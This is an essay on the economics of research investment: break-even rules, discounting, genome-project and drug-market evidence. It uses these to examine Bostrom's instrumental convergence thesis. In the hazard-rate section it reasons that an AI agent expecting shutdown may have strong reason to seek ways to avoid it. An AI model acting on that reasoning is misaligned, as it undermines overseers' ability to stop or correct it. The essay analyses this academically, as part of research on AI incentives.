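# When inventing new technology pays: research costs, time horizons and an agent's goals

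## The claim that capable agents seek better technology

An agent can pursue a goal with existing means, the methods and tools already available to it. Or it can first make a research investment, spending time or resources now to gain a method or device that does not yet exist. Firms, governments and individual scientists regularly face this choice, and economists have standard tools for analyzing it. Philosophers who write about advanced artificial intelligence argue that a sufficiently capable AI system would seek better technology almost whatever its goal, because better technology helps with almost everything. How plausible this prediction is depends on when inventing serves an agent's goal better than using existing means, which varies greatly between agents.

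American biologists faced this choice on a large scale in the 1980s, when they debated whether to read the whole human genome, which is about 3 billion nucleotides (the chemical units of DNA) long. In *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988), a National Research Council committee estimated the time and money this would take with existing methods. A skilled worker in a well-equipped laboratory could read 50,000 to 100,000 nucleotides a year, at $1 to $2 each. Even at the higher speed, which nobody had yet sustained for long, the genome would take 30,000 person-years and $3 billion. The longest continuous stretch of human DNA that anyone had read was 150,000 nucleotides, or 0.005 percent of the genome.

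The committee considered three options. The government could start sequencing at once, in one or a few big centers, with the technology it had. It could pay for better technology first, along with pilot projects of about a million nucleotides to test the improvements. Or it could make no special effort and leave the matter to ordinary science, in which case the committee expected to wait more than twenty years, perhaps forever. The committee chose the second option and asked for a series of 5- to 10-fold improvements in cost, efficiency or labor before anyone began sequencing on a large scale. Mapping the genome, which means locating genes and landmarks along the chromosomes, served the same final aim, but the committee wanted full-scale mapping to begin immediately, with methods improving along the way.

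The committee did not expect research to make the whole project cheap, either. It proposed spending $200 million a year for fifteen years. That total, also $3 billion, had to cover the maps, the genomes of other species, and central stores of data and materials as well.

By November 2002, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's archive of the project, the sequencing centers were reading more than 1,400 million nucleotides a year at under nine cents each. At the best speed of 1988, that would have taken 14,000 workers. The National Human Genome Research Institute (2013) estimated that a second genome, started as soon as the first was finished in 2003, would have taken three to four months and cost $30 million to $50 million. Ten years later the price was well below $10,000. But nobody tested the alternative of starting big centers in 1988 with the old methods. The tedium of using those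 methods might have led the centers to improve them too.

### Bostrom's argument

The best-known version of the general claim comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It distinguishes an agent's final goals, which it wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it wants because they help with something else. Final goals can be almost anything. An artificial agent might care only about counting the grains of sand on one beach. But Bostrom argues that some instrumental goals would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. This is the instrumental convergence thesis. His examples of convergent instrumental goals are staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming smarter, acquiring resources, and what he calls technological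 perfection.

Bostrom describes better technology, at its simplest, as "more efficient ways of transforming some given set of inputs into valued outputs". A software agent might want algorithms that let it think faster on the same hardware. An agent that has to build physical things might want engineering that produces a wider range of structures, more quickly and reliably, from less material and energy. Bostrom adds that the agent must weigh these benefits against the resources and effort needed to obtain the technology, learn to use it, and integrate it with the technologies it already has. He therefore claims only that agents "may often" have instrumental reasons to seek better technology.

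Whether a technology is better also depends on an agent's goals and social setting. Mechanized looms made textile production more efficient, but the handloom weavers who opposed them, the Luddites, may have had good reasons, because the looms would make their skills worthless. A more efficient loom is not an improvement for someone whose goal is to keep earning a living as a weaver. Bostrom therefore says that technological perfection can count as a convergent goal only if we judge a technology's costs and benefits in its social setting and by a particular agent's final values.

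He makes a much stronger claim about a "singleton", his term for a single top-level decision-maker with no serious rivals. He says a superintelligent singleton, one far more intelligent than any human, would have reason to perfect the technologies that let it shape the world as it prefers. These would probably include self-replicating spacecraft that could spread beyond the Solar System and a very capable way of manufacturing things, perhaps molecule by molecule. The singleton is the favorable case because nobody can copy its inventions, use them against it or stop it from applying them, and it has an enormous amount of matter to apply them to. Unlike the Luddites, who saw the benefits go to other people, it would receive them itself.

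Critics have mostly challenged the convergence thesis as it applies to power, but some of their arguments also apply to technology. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's thesis into the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals and the claim that a wide range of agents will pursue them. The first claim does not guarantee the second. Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He also quotes a recent version of the thesis, by Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, that names technological development as useful for almost any final goal.

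Because of research costs, a better technology can also be useful to an agent without being worth developing first, even if the agent has one goal and no scruples. In 1988, a faster sequencing machine would have helped every geneticist who wanted to read a gene, but a geneticist with only one gene to read should not necessarily have built one. As Bostrom words it, the thesis gives much stronger support to the claim that better technology would help an agent than to the claim that the agent should develop it first.

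In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds at least some truth in the thesis about power but doubts that it can predict much. One cannot always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its final goals. The Luddite example suggests a similar problem for ranking technologies. Tarsney thinks the thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, a case close to that of the singleton.

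Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. Bostrom speaks of raising the chances that the goal will be realized. That fits a goal an agent either achieves or doesn't, but it fits less well when the goal can be achieved to different degrees. For example, an agent that wants as much DNA sequence as possible may be certain to get some with or without research. Research changes how much it gets, and when.

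### When a singleton would decline to invent

In a footnote to his claim about the singleton (note 16), Bostrom gives five reasons why a singleton might leave some technology undeveloped.

- It may foresee that it will have no use for the technology.
- The development cost may be too large for the benefit it expects. This would be so if the technology never suited any of its ends, or if it had a very high discount rate, the yearly rate at which an agent counts later benefits and costs for less than present ones.
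- It may have a final value that forbids that line of research. An agent that wanted the other planets left alone, say, would not want spacecraft for settling them.
- It may be unsure that it will stay in one piece. A world government might avoid inventions that would help rebels, or easily made weapons of mass destruction that would be around if it ever fell apart.
- It may have made a binding strategic commitment not to develop the technology, which still holds even though developing it would now be convenient.

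He notes as well that a singleton would lack some reasons for invention that exist today, such as unwanted arms races.

Most of the list consists of special circumstances, such as a promise the singleton has made or a fear of revolt. These probably don't apply, and when they don't, the strong claim stands. Cost is different because every invention has one. Bostrom grants that a singleton will pass over a technology that costs more than it is worth to it. This reduces the strong claim to saying that a singleton will develop the technologies that are worth developing, given what it wants and how long it is prepared to wait. There are probably a great many of these for an agent that wants as much as possible of something and doesn't mind waiting a million years, but perhaps none for an agent that wants something modest within a few days. The claim therefore depends on the agent's goal and on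 its time horizon, which is how far ahead outcomes still matter to its choice.

None of this refutes Bostrom, who states the condition himself. He may well be right that most goals one could write down would meet it, for an agent with access to the resources of the cosmos. But the disagreement is largely about numbers, and he does not estimate what research costs, what it returns, or how high a discount rate would have to be before it "strongly discourages investment".

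### Weighing a cost now against benefits later

Economists have standard ways to compare costs and savings that occur at different times. Suppose a laboratory can spend £1,000 today to develop a machine that will save it £250 at the end of each of the next five years and then wear out.

Discounting converts a future benefit into its value today. If the yearly discount rate is r, a benefit B that arrives after t years has a present value of B / (1 + r)^t. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, sets r at 3.5 percent for the first thirty years, excluding inflation. At that rate, £1,000 is worth £966 today if it arrives in one year and £842 if it arrives in five. The discount factor, the weight on a benefit one period later, is therefore 0.966.

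*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) attributes only 0.5 points of the 3.5 percent to impatience. Another 2 points reflect the expectation that people will be richer later, when an extra pound will matter less to them, and 1 point reflects the risk of catastrophe. An agent might have any one of these reasons without the others. Freeman and Groom, whom the Treasury had commissioned, recommended a rate of 3 percent, and in September 2026 the radio station WDEZ reported that the Treasury would adopt it. At that rate, the £842 becomes £863.

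Net present value is the sum of all discounted benefits minus all discounted costs. The textbook publisher OpenStax says to accept a project if this figure is positive and reject it if it is negative. At 3.5 percent, the laboratory's five savings are worth £1,129 today, so the machine has a net present value of £129 and the laboratory should develop it. At 10 percent, the savings are worth £948 and the net present value is minus £52, so the laboratory should not. A small extra cost can also reverse the decision at the lower rate. If the staff need £150 worth of training before they can use the machine, one of the costs that Bostrom mentions, the net present value falls from £129 to minus £21.

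The payback period is the time until the benefits of an investment have covered its cost. Here it is four years, since four savings of £250 make £1,000. It is easy to work out, but Sauder Finance Fundamentals (2020), a set of teaching materials from the University of British Columbia, lists three things it leaves out: the lower value of later money, the greater risk of later money, and everything that happens after the cost is recovered. Suppose the machine lasted twenty years instead of five. The payback period would still be four years, but the net present value, even at 10 percent, would rise from minus £52 to about £1,130. The years after payback can matter a good deal for research. The UK government has its officials assess most proposals over ten years, but it names research and development among the kinds of proposal whose costs or benefits may continue for more than sixty years.

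A sunk cost, one that the agent has already paid and cannot recover, should not affect what it does next. Say the laboratory has spent £600 on its machine when it learns that finishing will take another £900, for a total of £1,500. The savings are still worth £1,129, so it should never have started. But it should now finish, because the remaining £900 is less than the savings. If finishing would take another £1,200, it should stop. An agent halfway through a research project should therefore compare the benefit with only the remaining cost, and may be right to finish a project that it should not have started.

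Whether inventing new technology pays for a particular agent depends mainly on six things, and the genome project involved all of them. The first is the size of the goal. Someone who wanted only the 150,000 nucleotides around the growth-hormone gene could get them in two or three years with one worker and existing methods, and Bostrom considers even smaller goals, such as that of an agent that wants 32 paperclips. The second is patience, and the committee was prepared to plan over fifteen years. The third is uncertainty, since experts disagreed widely about which of the new sequencing methods would turn out best. The fourth is outside progress. Groups in California, Europe and Japan were already automating parts of the work and would presumably have continued without any genome project. The fifth is the presence of rivals. The committee counted on competition between laboratories to stimulate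 research, though competitors can also copy an invention or get there first. The sixth is speed of thought. A much faster mind might have designed a better sequencing machine in an afternoon, but testing it would still have meant waiting for DNA fragments to move slowly through the gel.

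## Fixed research costs and the size of the goal

The size of an agent's goal matters because the agent only has to invent a technology once and can then use it as often as it likes. It needs more of most other inputs when the goal is larger. A company that wants to make twice as many hooks needs about twice as much wire, but it doesn't need to invent the hook again.

The economist Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this difference. His paper *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) treats a technology as a set of instructions for combining raw materials. These instructions are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of them takes nothing away from anyone else's. A skill such as the ability to add is rival, because the person who has it can only be in one place at a time. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, whereas copying a design costs almost nothing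 compared with creating it. Developing new instructions is therefore a fixed cost, which an agent pays once no matter how much it uses them.

In Romer's example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. With a $10 million factory and 100 workers, it makes 100,000 drives a year, with a total capacity of 2 trillion bytes. A second factory and another 100 workers would double that without any more design work. If the firm also doubled the engineering time, it could design a 30-megabyte drive, and the two factories would produce 6 trillion bytes of storage a year. Doubling every input, including the research, would therefore triple the output. A firm with ten factories has much more reason to pay for the extra 10,000 hours than a firm with one, because the hours cost the same and improve ten times as many drives.

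### The break-even rule

Suppose an agent wants N units of something, and ignore for now how long the research takes. With existing means, each unit costs c0. Research costing F would lower that to c1. The agent pays c0 × N if it does no research and F + c1 × N if it does, so research is cheaper when

N > F / (c0 − c1).

Say the unit cost falls from $10 to $4 and the research costs $6,000. The agent saves $6 on each unit, so it needs 1,000 units to get its money back.

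| Units wanted | Total cost with existing means | Total cost with research first |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | $320 | $6,128 |
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 10,000 | $100,000 | $46,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $10,000,000 | $4,006,000 |

An agent that wants 32 units, like Bostrom's paperclip maker, would save only $192, so it should pay at most that much for the research. Even if the invention made the units free, the agent would save only $320. In general, the most an agent should spend on making a goal cheaper is what the goal would cost with existing means. An agent can apply this limit without forecasting how good the invention will be.

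The genome figures show how much the ceiling can vary. At the 1988 price of about $1 per nucleotide, a fivefold improvement would have saved $2.4 billion on the whole genome. On the 150,000 nucleotides around the growth-hormone gene, it would have saved $120,000, which might not have paid one good engineer's salary for long.

The rule applies separately to each further improvement. If another $6,000 would cut the unit cost from $4 to $3, the agent would save $1 more per unit and would need more than 6,000 units to justify the expense. An agent that wants 3,000 units should therefore pay for only the first improvement.

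Research can also fail. Let p be the probability of failure, and suppose the agent learns the outcome only after spending the whole of F, and then falls back on existing means. If it cares about its average cost, research pays when

N > F / ((1 − p) × (c0 − c1)).

If the research has an even chance of failing, the threshold in the example rises from 1,000 units to 2,000. If the chance of failure is 90 percent, it rises to 10,000. The agent that wants 32 units should pay at most $96 for an even chance of success. If the first $1,000 of spending revealed whether the rest would succeed, research with an even chance of success would cost $3,500 on average, and the threshold would fall from 2,000 units to about 1,167.

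Some agents want as many units as they can get, and their budget sets the limit. Again leaving aside the chance of failure, such an agent with $10,000 gets 1,000 units whether it uses existing means or does the research first. With $20,000, it gets 2,000 units from existing means and 3,500 after research. But with $8,000, it gets 800 units from existing means and only 500 after research. So an unlimited goal doesn't by itself give an agent reason to invent. A poor agent with such a goal may do better to acquire resources first.

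### When existing means cannot reach the goal

The break-even rule compares two ways of reaching the same goal. Sometimes there is only one. If no known method works at any price, the agent has no c0 to compare with, and it has to weigh the research against the value of the goal itself. Call this value V, the most the agent would give up to have its N units. Research then pays when

(1 − p) × (V − c1 × N) > F.

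The number of units hardly matters here. An agent that wants a single unit, which would cost $4 to make after $6,000 of research, should go ahead if the unit is worth more than $6,004 to it. If the research has an even chance of failing, the unit has to be worth more than $12,004. For an agent that cares about nothing else, the goal may be worth everything it owns, so even a very small goal can justify a great deal of research.

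Many inventions lower the cost of achieving some goals and make others achievable for the first time. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2014) mentions gout, for which decades-old generic drugs did not work well for everyone. A new drug offered at most an improvement to patients whom the old drugs helped, but it might have been the only thing that worked for other patients.

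This distinction has mixed implications for Bostrom's thesis. An agent has the strongest reason to invent when it can't reach its goal otherwise, but in such cases the invention it needs is often useful only for that goal. A gout drug, for example, wouldn't help an agent whose goal is to count grains of sand. Spacecraft that can reach other stars are an exception, since they would help with any goal that needs more matter than the Solar System contains.

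### Sharing the cost, buying and copying

Economists call technologies like electricity and the computer general-purpose because they help with many different tasks. To apply the break-even rule to such a technology, an agent adds up the savings from all the technology's uses. If the $6,000 invention saved $192 on each of 32 goals, it would save $6,144 in all and be barely worth developing, though no single goal would justify it. If adapting the invention to each goal cost $10, the total saving would drop to $5,824 and the research would no longer pay for itself.

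Algorithms that let an agent think faster, Bostrom's example, are a technology of this kind because nearly every goal involves some thinking. For an agent with one modest goal, the savings from better algorithms across all its subtasks can't exceed what the whole goal would cost with existing means. If that cost is $320, the research can't save the agent more than $320, even if the goal is divided into a thousand subtasks.

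An agent can also get a technology that someone else has developed. Suppose a hundred agents each want 32 units. Each would save only $192 with the technology, so none should fund the $6,000 of research alone, but together they want 3,200 units and would save $19,200. One inventor could do the research and sell the design to all hundred for $100 each. The inventor would make $4,000, and each buyer would come out $92 ahead. This works because, as Romer stresses, the design costs almost nothing to copy. The inventor also needs a way to stop people from copying it for free, since sales must bring in at least $6,000 to cover the research.

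If an agent can buy or copy a technology, the relevant cost is that of the cheapest way to obtain it, which is often much less than F. Agents with small goals may therefore seek better technology quite often but hardly ever invent any.

### Information and scale

Research often shows which method to use without producing a new device, and this knowledge is also worth more to an agent with a bigger goal. Suppose an agent has a reliable method that costs $10 per unit and an untried method that has a one-in-four chance of costing $4 per unit and otherwise costs $16. The untried method costs $13 on average, so without further information the agent should use the reliable one. A perfect test would let the agent switch when the untried method is cheap, bringing the average cost down to $8.50. The test is then worth $1.50 per unit, or $48 to an agent that wants 32 units and $1,500 to one that wants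 1,000. The test's own cost probably depends little on how many units the agent wants.

Wilson (1975), in *Informational Economies of Scale*, showed that better information also justifies operating on a larger scale, which in turn justifies buying better information. In his examples, these two effects together leave no limit to the best scale of operation, even though physical production has no economies of scale. Real operations presumably face other limits, such as a shortage of customers or raw materials.

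A weak test can be a waste of money even for a large operation. Suppose the test is right only 60 percent of the time, whether or not the untried method is cheap. A favorable result then raises the chance that the method is cheap from 25 percent to 33 percent. Its average cost is still $12, more than the reliable method's, so the agent sticks with the reliable method whatever the result and has paid for the test for nothing. In this example, a test that is right less than 75 percent of the time has no value. A test that is right 90 percent of the time is worth $900 to the agent that wants 1,000 units.

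The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a more general result of this kind in 1984. Under certain conditions, the marginal value of a small amount of information is zero. In *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information*, Chade and Schlee (2000) point out that because free information never makes an agent worse off, its marginal value must then rise over some range if it is useful at all. They also note that if every unit of information costs money, including the first, buying a very small amount is worse than buying none.

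It is less clear how often this happens. Radner and Stiglitz gave a few exceptions, and Chade and Schlee (2001) point out in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* that the original assumptions exclude most models of how much information to acquire. The result also depends on how one measures the amount of information. Whitmeyer (2024) finds in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* that one natural measure always gives diminishing returns, while another almost never does. So the theorem is not a general argument against small pilot studies. A pilot is worth considering if it could plausibly produce a result that would change what the agent does next.

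### Evidence from drug research

If the break-even rule describes real behavior, more research should go into inventions with more uses. Drugs are a good test, because developing one is very expensive and firms can aim their research at a particular disease. But a good drug enlarges its own market, so if sales and invention are correlated, either could be causing the other.

Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, got around this by using changes in the American population. They worked out which age groups used each of 33 categories of drugs, then calculated how the market for each category would have changed between 1970 and 2000 if nothing but the sizes and incomes of those age groups had changed. As the baby boomers aged, the markets for young people's drugs shrank and those for middle-aged people's drugs grew, regardless of progress in drug research.

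New drugs followed the same pattern. When the potential market grew by 1 percent, the number of new non-generic drugs rose by about 4 percent, and the number with an active ingredient new to the United States rose by 4 to 6 percent. Acemoglu and Linn also found that actual sales rose by about 4 percent when the potential market grew by 1 percent, so invention grew roughly in proportion to sales. Their theoretical model also has a threshold. Firms do no research on a type of drug unless the yearly profit from owning the best one exceeds the yearly interest on the average cost of inventing it.

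Dubois and colleagues found a much weaker response. They used sales in 14 countries from 1997 to 2007 to estimate what each drug would earn over its lifetime. To isolate changes in demand that new drugs had not caused, they used population, national income and deaths from the relevant diseases. On average, a 10 percent larger market brought only 2.3 percent more new drugs. Their possible explanations include lower profit margins as more firms compete, duplicated work among firms, and a shrinking supply of easy discoveries.

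They calculated that it takes about $2.5 billion of extra lifetime revenue to get one more drug developed. This is fairly close to what the break-even rule implies. Estimates at the time put the cost of developing a drug at $800 million to $1 billion, including the cost of failures. If production, distribution and marketing take half of revenue, as industry sources suggested, a drug has to bring in $1.6 billion to $2 billion to cover its research.

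In *The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Filson, Van Nuys and colleagues (2025) give the most recent estimate and try to reconcile the earlier ones. They conclude that a 10 percent fall in expected US revenue typically reduces innovation by between 2.5 and 15 percent in the long run. The range is wide, and one of the models behind it is Filson's own, but every study they reviewed found that less revenue means less innovation. The immediate response may be larger than the lasting one, because a rush of new projects makes firms expect more competition and start fewer projects later. One study, which they treat as measuring only the short run, found that after Congress gave older Americans drug coverage under Medicare in 2003, the number of drugs entering their first human trials rose to 51 percent above the expected trend by 2008–2010.

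The effect may not extend to basic science. Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021), in *Market Size and Research*, studied the same change in Medicare and found no causal effect of market size on biomedical research over the following decade. This research is the earlier stage that supplies drug developers with discoveries. Perhaps the researchers doing it don't consider future sales, or perhaps a discovery has too many possible uses for any one market to matter much.

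Rare diseases show what happens near the threshold. Firms marketed only 10 drugs for rare diseases in the United States in the decade before 1983, according to *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?* (Yin, 2006). Some firms had promising drugs but did not develop them because trials would have cost too much for the likely sales. The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 gave firms a tax credit worth half the cost of clinical trials, and an amendment the next year extended it to drugs for any disease with fewer than 200,000 American patients. Trials accounted for about two-thirds of the cost of a new drug, so the credit lowered the total by about a third. In the earlier example, that would reduce the research cost from $6,000 to $4,000 and the threshold from 1,000 units to 667, which is still far above a goal of 32 units.

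The results fit this quite well. Arno, Bonuck and Davis (1995), in *Rare Diseases Drug Development and AIDS*, report that the government licensed 87 orphan drugs in the Act's first decade. That count can't separate the Act's effect from that of other changes, so Yin (2008), in *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation*, compared rare diseases with uncommon ones that just missed qualifying. He estimates that the Act raised the yearly number of new trials for long-recognized rare diseases by 68 percent. The increase lasted for the more common of these diseases but was confined to the first few years for the rarest, probably because firms were finishing drugs they had shelved. Yin suggests that tax credits do less in small markets because they don't increase what a firm earns on each sale.

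The Act also gave firms a reason to make their markets look smaller. Some defined a narrow subgroup of patients with a common disease, won the credit for treating that subgroup, and then sold the drug more widely. Yin attributes about a quarter of the trials that the Act generated to this practice. In 2017 Congress halved the credit, to 25 percent. Yang (2022), in *The Association Between the Orphan Drug Tax Credit Reduction*, found fewer orphan drugs in development afterward, but the sample was small and the difference may have been due to chance.

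Market size seems to affect patients as well. Lichtenberg and Waldfogel (2003), in *Does Misery Love Company?*, found that people with more common conditions were more likely to take a drug for them and lived longer. After the Act, drug use and longevity grew faster among people with rare diseases. In a later version of the study, Lichtenberg and Waldfogel conclude that the Act reduced the advantage of having a common disease but did not remove it.

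## Discount rates, deadlines and the risk of being stopped

The break-even rule counts a saving in twenty years the same as a saving tomorrow, and it assumes that the agent will still be around for both. But research uses resources now and brings benefits later, so an agent with a short time horizon may have no reason to do it, even if its goal is large.

An agent's time horizon can be short for four reasons. The agent may discount later benefits at a steady rate. It may have a fixed deadline, after which nothing counts. It may face a constant risk that someone will shut it down or replace it. Or it may be biased toward the present, so it gives extra weight to what happens now and treats all later dates much alike. All four make quick results more attractive, but they affect research in different ways.

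### Steady discounting and fixed deadlines

Suppose the agent in the earlier example makes 500 units a year. The research still costs $6,000, which the agent pays now, and still saves $6 per unit, or $3,000 a year. But the research takes five years, and the savings stop at a deadline T years from now, when the agent no longer needs any units. Without discounting, the agent saves $3,000 × (T − 5), so the research recovers its cost if T is at least 7.

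To add discounting, it is easiest to let benefits lose value continuously instead of once a year. A benefit that arrives after t years then has a weight of e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. (A continuous rate of 5 percent is the same as a yearly rate of 5.13 percent.) Today's value of all the savings is

3,000 × (e^(−5r) − e^(−rT)) / r,

and the research pays if this is more than 6,000.

| Discount rate | Earliest deadline at which research pays | Value today of the savings with no deadline |
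|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 years | unlimited |
| 5% | 7.75 years | $46,700 |
| 10% | 9 years | $18,200 |
| 15% | 11.7 years | $9,400 |
| 18% | 17 years | $6,800 |
| 20% | never | $5,500 |

A low discount rate makes little difference. At 5 percent, the agent needs only nine more months than it would with no discounting. But above roughly 19 percent the research never pays, however late the deadline, because even an endless stream of savings is worth less than $6,000 today. This limit depends heavily on how long the research takes. It would be 50 percent if the research took no time and just under 9 percent if it took twenty years.

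Published discount rates fall on both sides of these limits. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a review of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33 percent a year on average, though estimates varied enormously. Models of whole economies typically use about 5 percent. A typical participant in those experiments should therefore turn down the five-year project, even though it would be worth accepting at the rate used in the models.

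A larger goal can make up for impatience. At a discount rate of 30 percent, the research would pay if it saved about $8,070 a year instead of $3,000. But if the agent needs everything within four years, a five-year research project is useless to it, no matter how large its goal. A company manager who expects to leave in four years may be in a similar position.

### The risk of being shut down or replaced

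Now suppose the agent has no deadline and does not mind waiting, but faces the same risk of being shut down each year. If the hazard rate is h, its chance of still running after t years is e^(−ht). If the agent also discounts at rate r, a benefit after t years has an expected value today of e^(−(r + h)t) times its size, so the hazard rate adds to the discount rate. The 1 percentage point for catastrophe in the UK government's discount rate is such a hazard rate. A perfectly patient agent with a 20 percent hazard rate should reject the five-year project, just like an agent that faces no such risk but discounts at 20 percent.

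In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) derive the rule that an agent in such cases should wait as long as the reward is growing faster, in percentage terms, than the combined discount rate. Suppose each year of research adds the same amount to the value of an invention, and the agent receives that value when it stops. The value grows by about a tenth in the tenth year and about a twentieth in the twentieth. An agent that discounts at 5 percent should therefore stop after twenty years. Adding a hazard rate of 5 percent would cut this to ten years.

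A constant risk of being stopped is still less discouraging than a fixed deadline that gives the agent the same expected lifetime. An agent that will certainly stop in six years gets one year of savings, or $3,000, from the $6,000 project. If it instead faces a constant risk and lasts six years on average, the expected savings are about $7,800, because it may last much longer than six years. The project pays if an agent facing a constant risk expects to last a little over five years on average, compared with seven years for an agent with a known end date.

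Uncertainty about the risk also favors research. If the hazard rate is equally likely to be zero or 40 percent and the agent has a deadline in ten years, the savings are worth about $7,900, compared with $3,500 at a known hazard rate of 20 percent. Most of the value comes from the possibility that there is no risk. Tannira and Bettencourt show that averaging over many possible hazard rates makes the effective discount rate fall as the delay gets longer. One such pattern is hyperbolic discounting, in which a benefit's weight falls as 1 / (1 + kt). If a hyperbolic curve and a steady discount rate both halve a benefit's value in five years, its weight after twenty years is 1/5 under the hyperbolic curve and 1/16 under the steady rate.

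It also matters whether stopping the agent would end the work toward its goal. Growiec and Prettner compare a selfish person, who counts the risks of both death and human extinction, with a family line that cares about all its members equally. If births replace deaths, only extinction matters to the family line. Similarly, an agent that only wants its units made cheaply may not care who makes them. Bostrom points out that software agents could copy themselves exactly, so they may have little reason to preserve any particular copy as long as something still pursues the goal. Suppose an agent with a 20 percent hazard rate must finish the invention itself, but someone else would then use it for ten years whatever happened to the agent. The savings would be worth $11,000, and the project would pay.

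An agent may be able to change its hazard rate, unlike its impatience. Growiec and Prettner argue that people who recognize a high risk of extinction become more impatient and so have less incentive to invest in preventing it. This is right for small reductions in risk. If an agent values its existence at $1 a year and has no other reason to discount, cutting the hazard rate from 2 percent to 1 percent is worth $50, while cutting it from 20 percent to 19 percent is worth only 26 cents. But removing the risk entirely is worth more when the risk is high. If the agent also discounts at 5 percent, removing a 20 percent hazard is worth $16, while removing a 2 percent hazard is worth less than $6. An agent that expects to be shut down may therefore have little reason to develop better tools for its work, but a strong reason to look for a way to avoid shutdown.

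### Planning research and never starting it

Present bias can stop an agent from doing research that it intends to do. *Artificial Finance* (2025) takes the standard model of this bias from the economist David Laibson. In that model, the agent multiplies the value of everything in the future by an extra factor, beta, on top of any steady discounting. If beta is below 1, the agent's choices are inconsistent over time.

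An agent with no steady discounting and a beta of 0.5 is considering the same project, with a deadline in fifteen years. If it starts now, it pays $6,000 at full weight and gets ten years of savings at half weight, for a net value of $9,000. If it starts next year, it loses a year of savings, but the cost also counts at half weight, so the net value is $10,500. It therefore decides to wait, then makes the same comparison the next year and postpones again. After seven years the deadline is too close and the agent drops the project, missing the net saving of $24,000 it would have made by starting immediately.

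In this example, any agent with a beta below two-thirds will behave this way unless it foresees the problem. An agent with a steady discount rate will not, because whenever starting next year is worthwhile for it, starting now is better. A present-biased agent could avoid the problem by signing a contract today that forces it to start next year, and it would gladly sign.

Uncertainty about shutdown need not cause this kind of postponement, even though it also makes the discount rate fall with delay. Each year an agent survives is some evidence that its hazard rate is low, which makes long projects more attractive. In the example with two possible hazard rates, an agent that survives five years can be 88 percent sure that it faces no risk.

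### When the agent can spend only so much a year

So far the agent has paid for the research all at once. If it instead spends $1,200 a year over the five years, the highest discount rate at which the project can pay rises from about 19 percent to 25 percent, because the agent also discounts the later payments.

Often the yearly spending limit determines how long the research takes. There may be only so many qualified engineers, for instance. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, begins with the case where the agent knows the total cost before turning to uncertain costs. Let K be the total cost, k the most the agent can usefully spend in a year, and V the value of success, which the agent receives at the end. The research takes K/k years. Setting the discounted value of success equal to the discounted spending gives the largest cost worth accepting:

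K* = (k/r) × ln(1 + rV/k).

Suppose success is worth $10 million and the agent can spend $2 million a year. With no discounting, it should accept a cost of up to $10 million. At a discount rate of 10 percent the limit is $8.1 million, and at 20 percent it is $6.9 million. The agent breaks even at these limits. At 10 percent, for example, spending $8.1 million takes about four years, and a $10 million success that far away is worth $6.7 million today. The spending is spread over those four years, so it is also worth $6.7 million today.

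Because of the logarithm in this formula, the research cost an agent should accept grows more slowly than the value of success. If success were worth $1 billion, a hundred times as much as before, an agent that didn't discount would accept a hundred times the cost. An agent with a 10 percent discount rate should accept only $79 million, less than ten times as much as before. Spending more than that would take over 39 years, and at that discount rate few benefits are large enough to make up for the delay. An impatient agent needs to be able to spend faster to justify much more expensive research.

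### Does discounting put an end to expansion?

Bostrom argues in a footnote that an agent that discounts exponentially need not eventually stop expanding into space. Nothing travels faster than light, so the agent can gain resources only so fast, and those it will gain in the far future are worth almost nothing to it today. But the resources it would use to send a probe 100 million years from now are also worth almost nothing today, because the same discount factor applies to them.

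Suppose a probe costs C and brings in resources worth B after L years. If the agent sends it t years from now, the net value today is

e^(−rt) × (B × e^(−rL) − C).

Changing t scales the whole expression but never changes its sign. If a probe is worth sending today, an identical one will be worth sending in 100 million years. So Bostrom is right that steady discounting doesn't by itself end expansion.

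But by the same formula, a project that isn't worth starting today won't be worth starting later. At a discount rate of 20 percent, for example, the $6,000 research project is a bad investment whenever it starts. The delay L between cost and benefit stays in the brackets. If a probe takes 40 years to pay off, the resources must be worth 1.5 times its cost at a discount rate of 1 percent, 7.4 times at 5 percent, and about 3,000 times at 20 percent. Bostrom mentions that the comparison holds only up to a constant factor, and that factor can determine whether a project with a long lag is worth starting.

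Bostrom also assumes that the agent launches later probes with resources it has recently acquired, presumably near the edge of its territory. If the agent has to bring the benefits home, L grows with distance, and discounting eventually stops the expansion.

A patient agent has the strongest reason to invent a self-reproducing probe, because it has to build only the first one and that probe's descendants do the remaining work. Bostrom suggests that over long periods the agent would gain resources at a rate roughly proportional to the square of the time since launch. The total present value of those resources is then proportional to 1/r³, where r is the discount rate, so it falls by a factor of 1,000 when r rises from 1 percent to 10 percent. Agents with similar discount rates could therefore disagree about whether inventing such a probe is worthwhile.

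### Discounting in theorems about power

Researchers who train AI agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards agents for good outcomes, usually use a discount factor below 1. According to Tannira and Bettencourt, they do this mostly for computational convenience. With a factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 69 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one. The time this represents depends on the length of a step and, for an agent that thinks very fast, on whether discounting follows calendar time or the agent's own thinking time.

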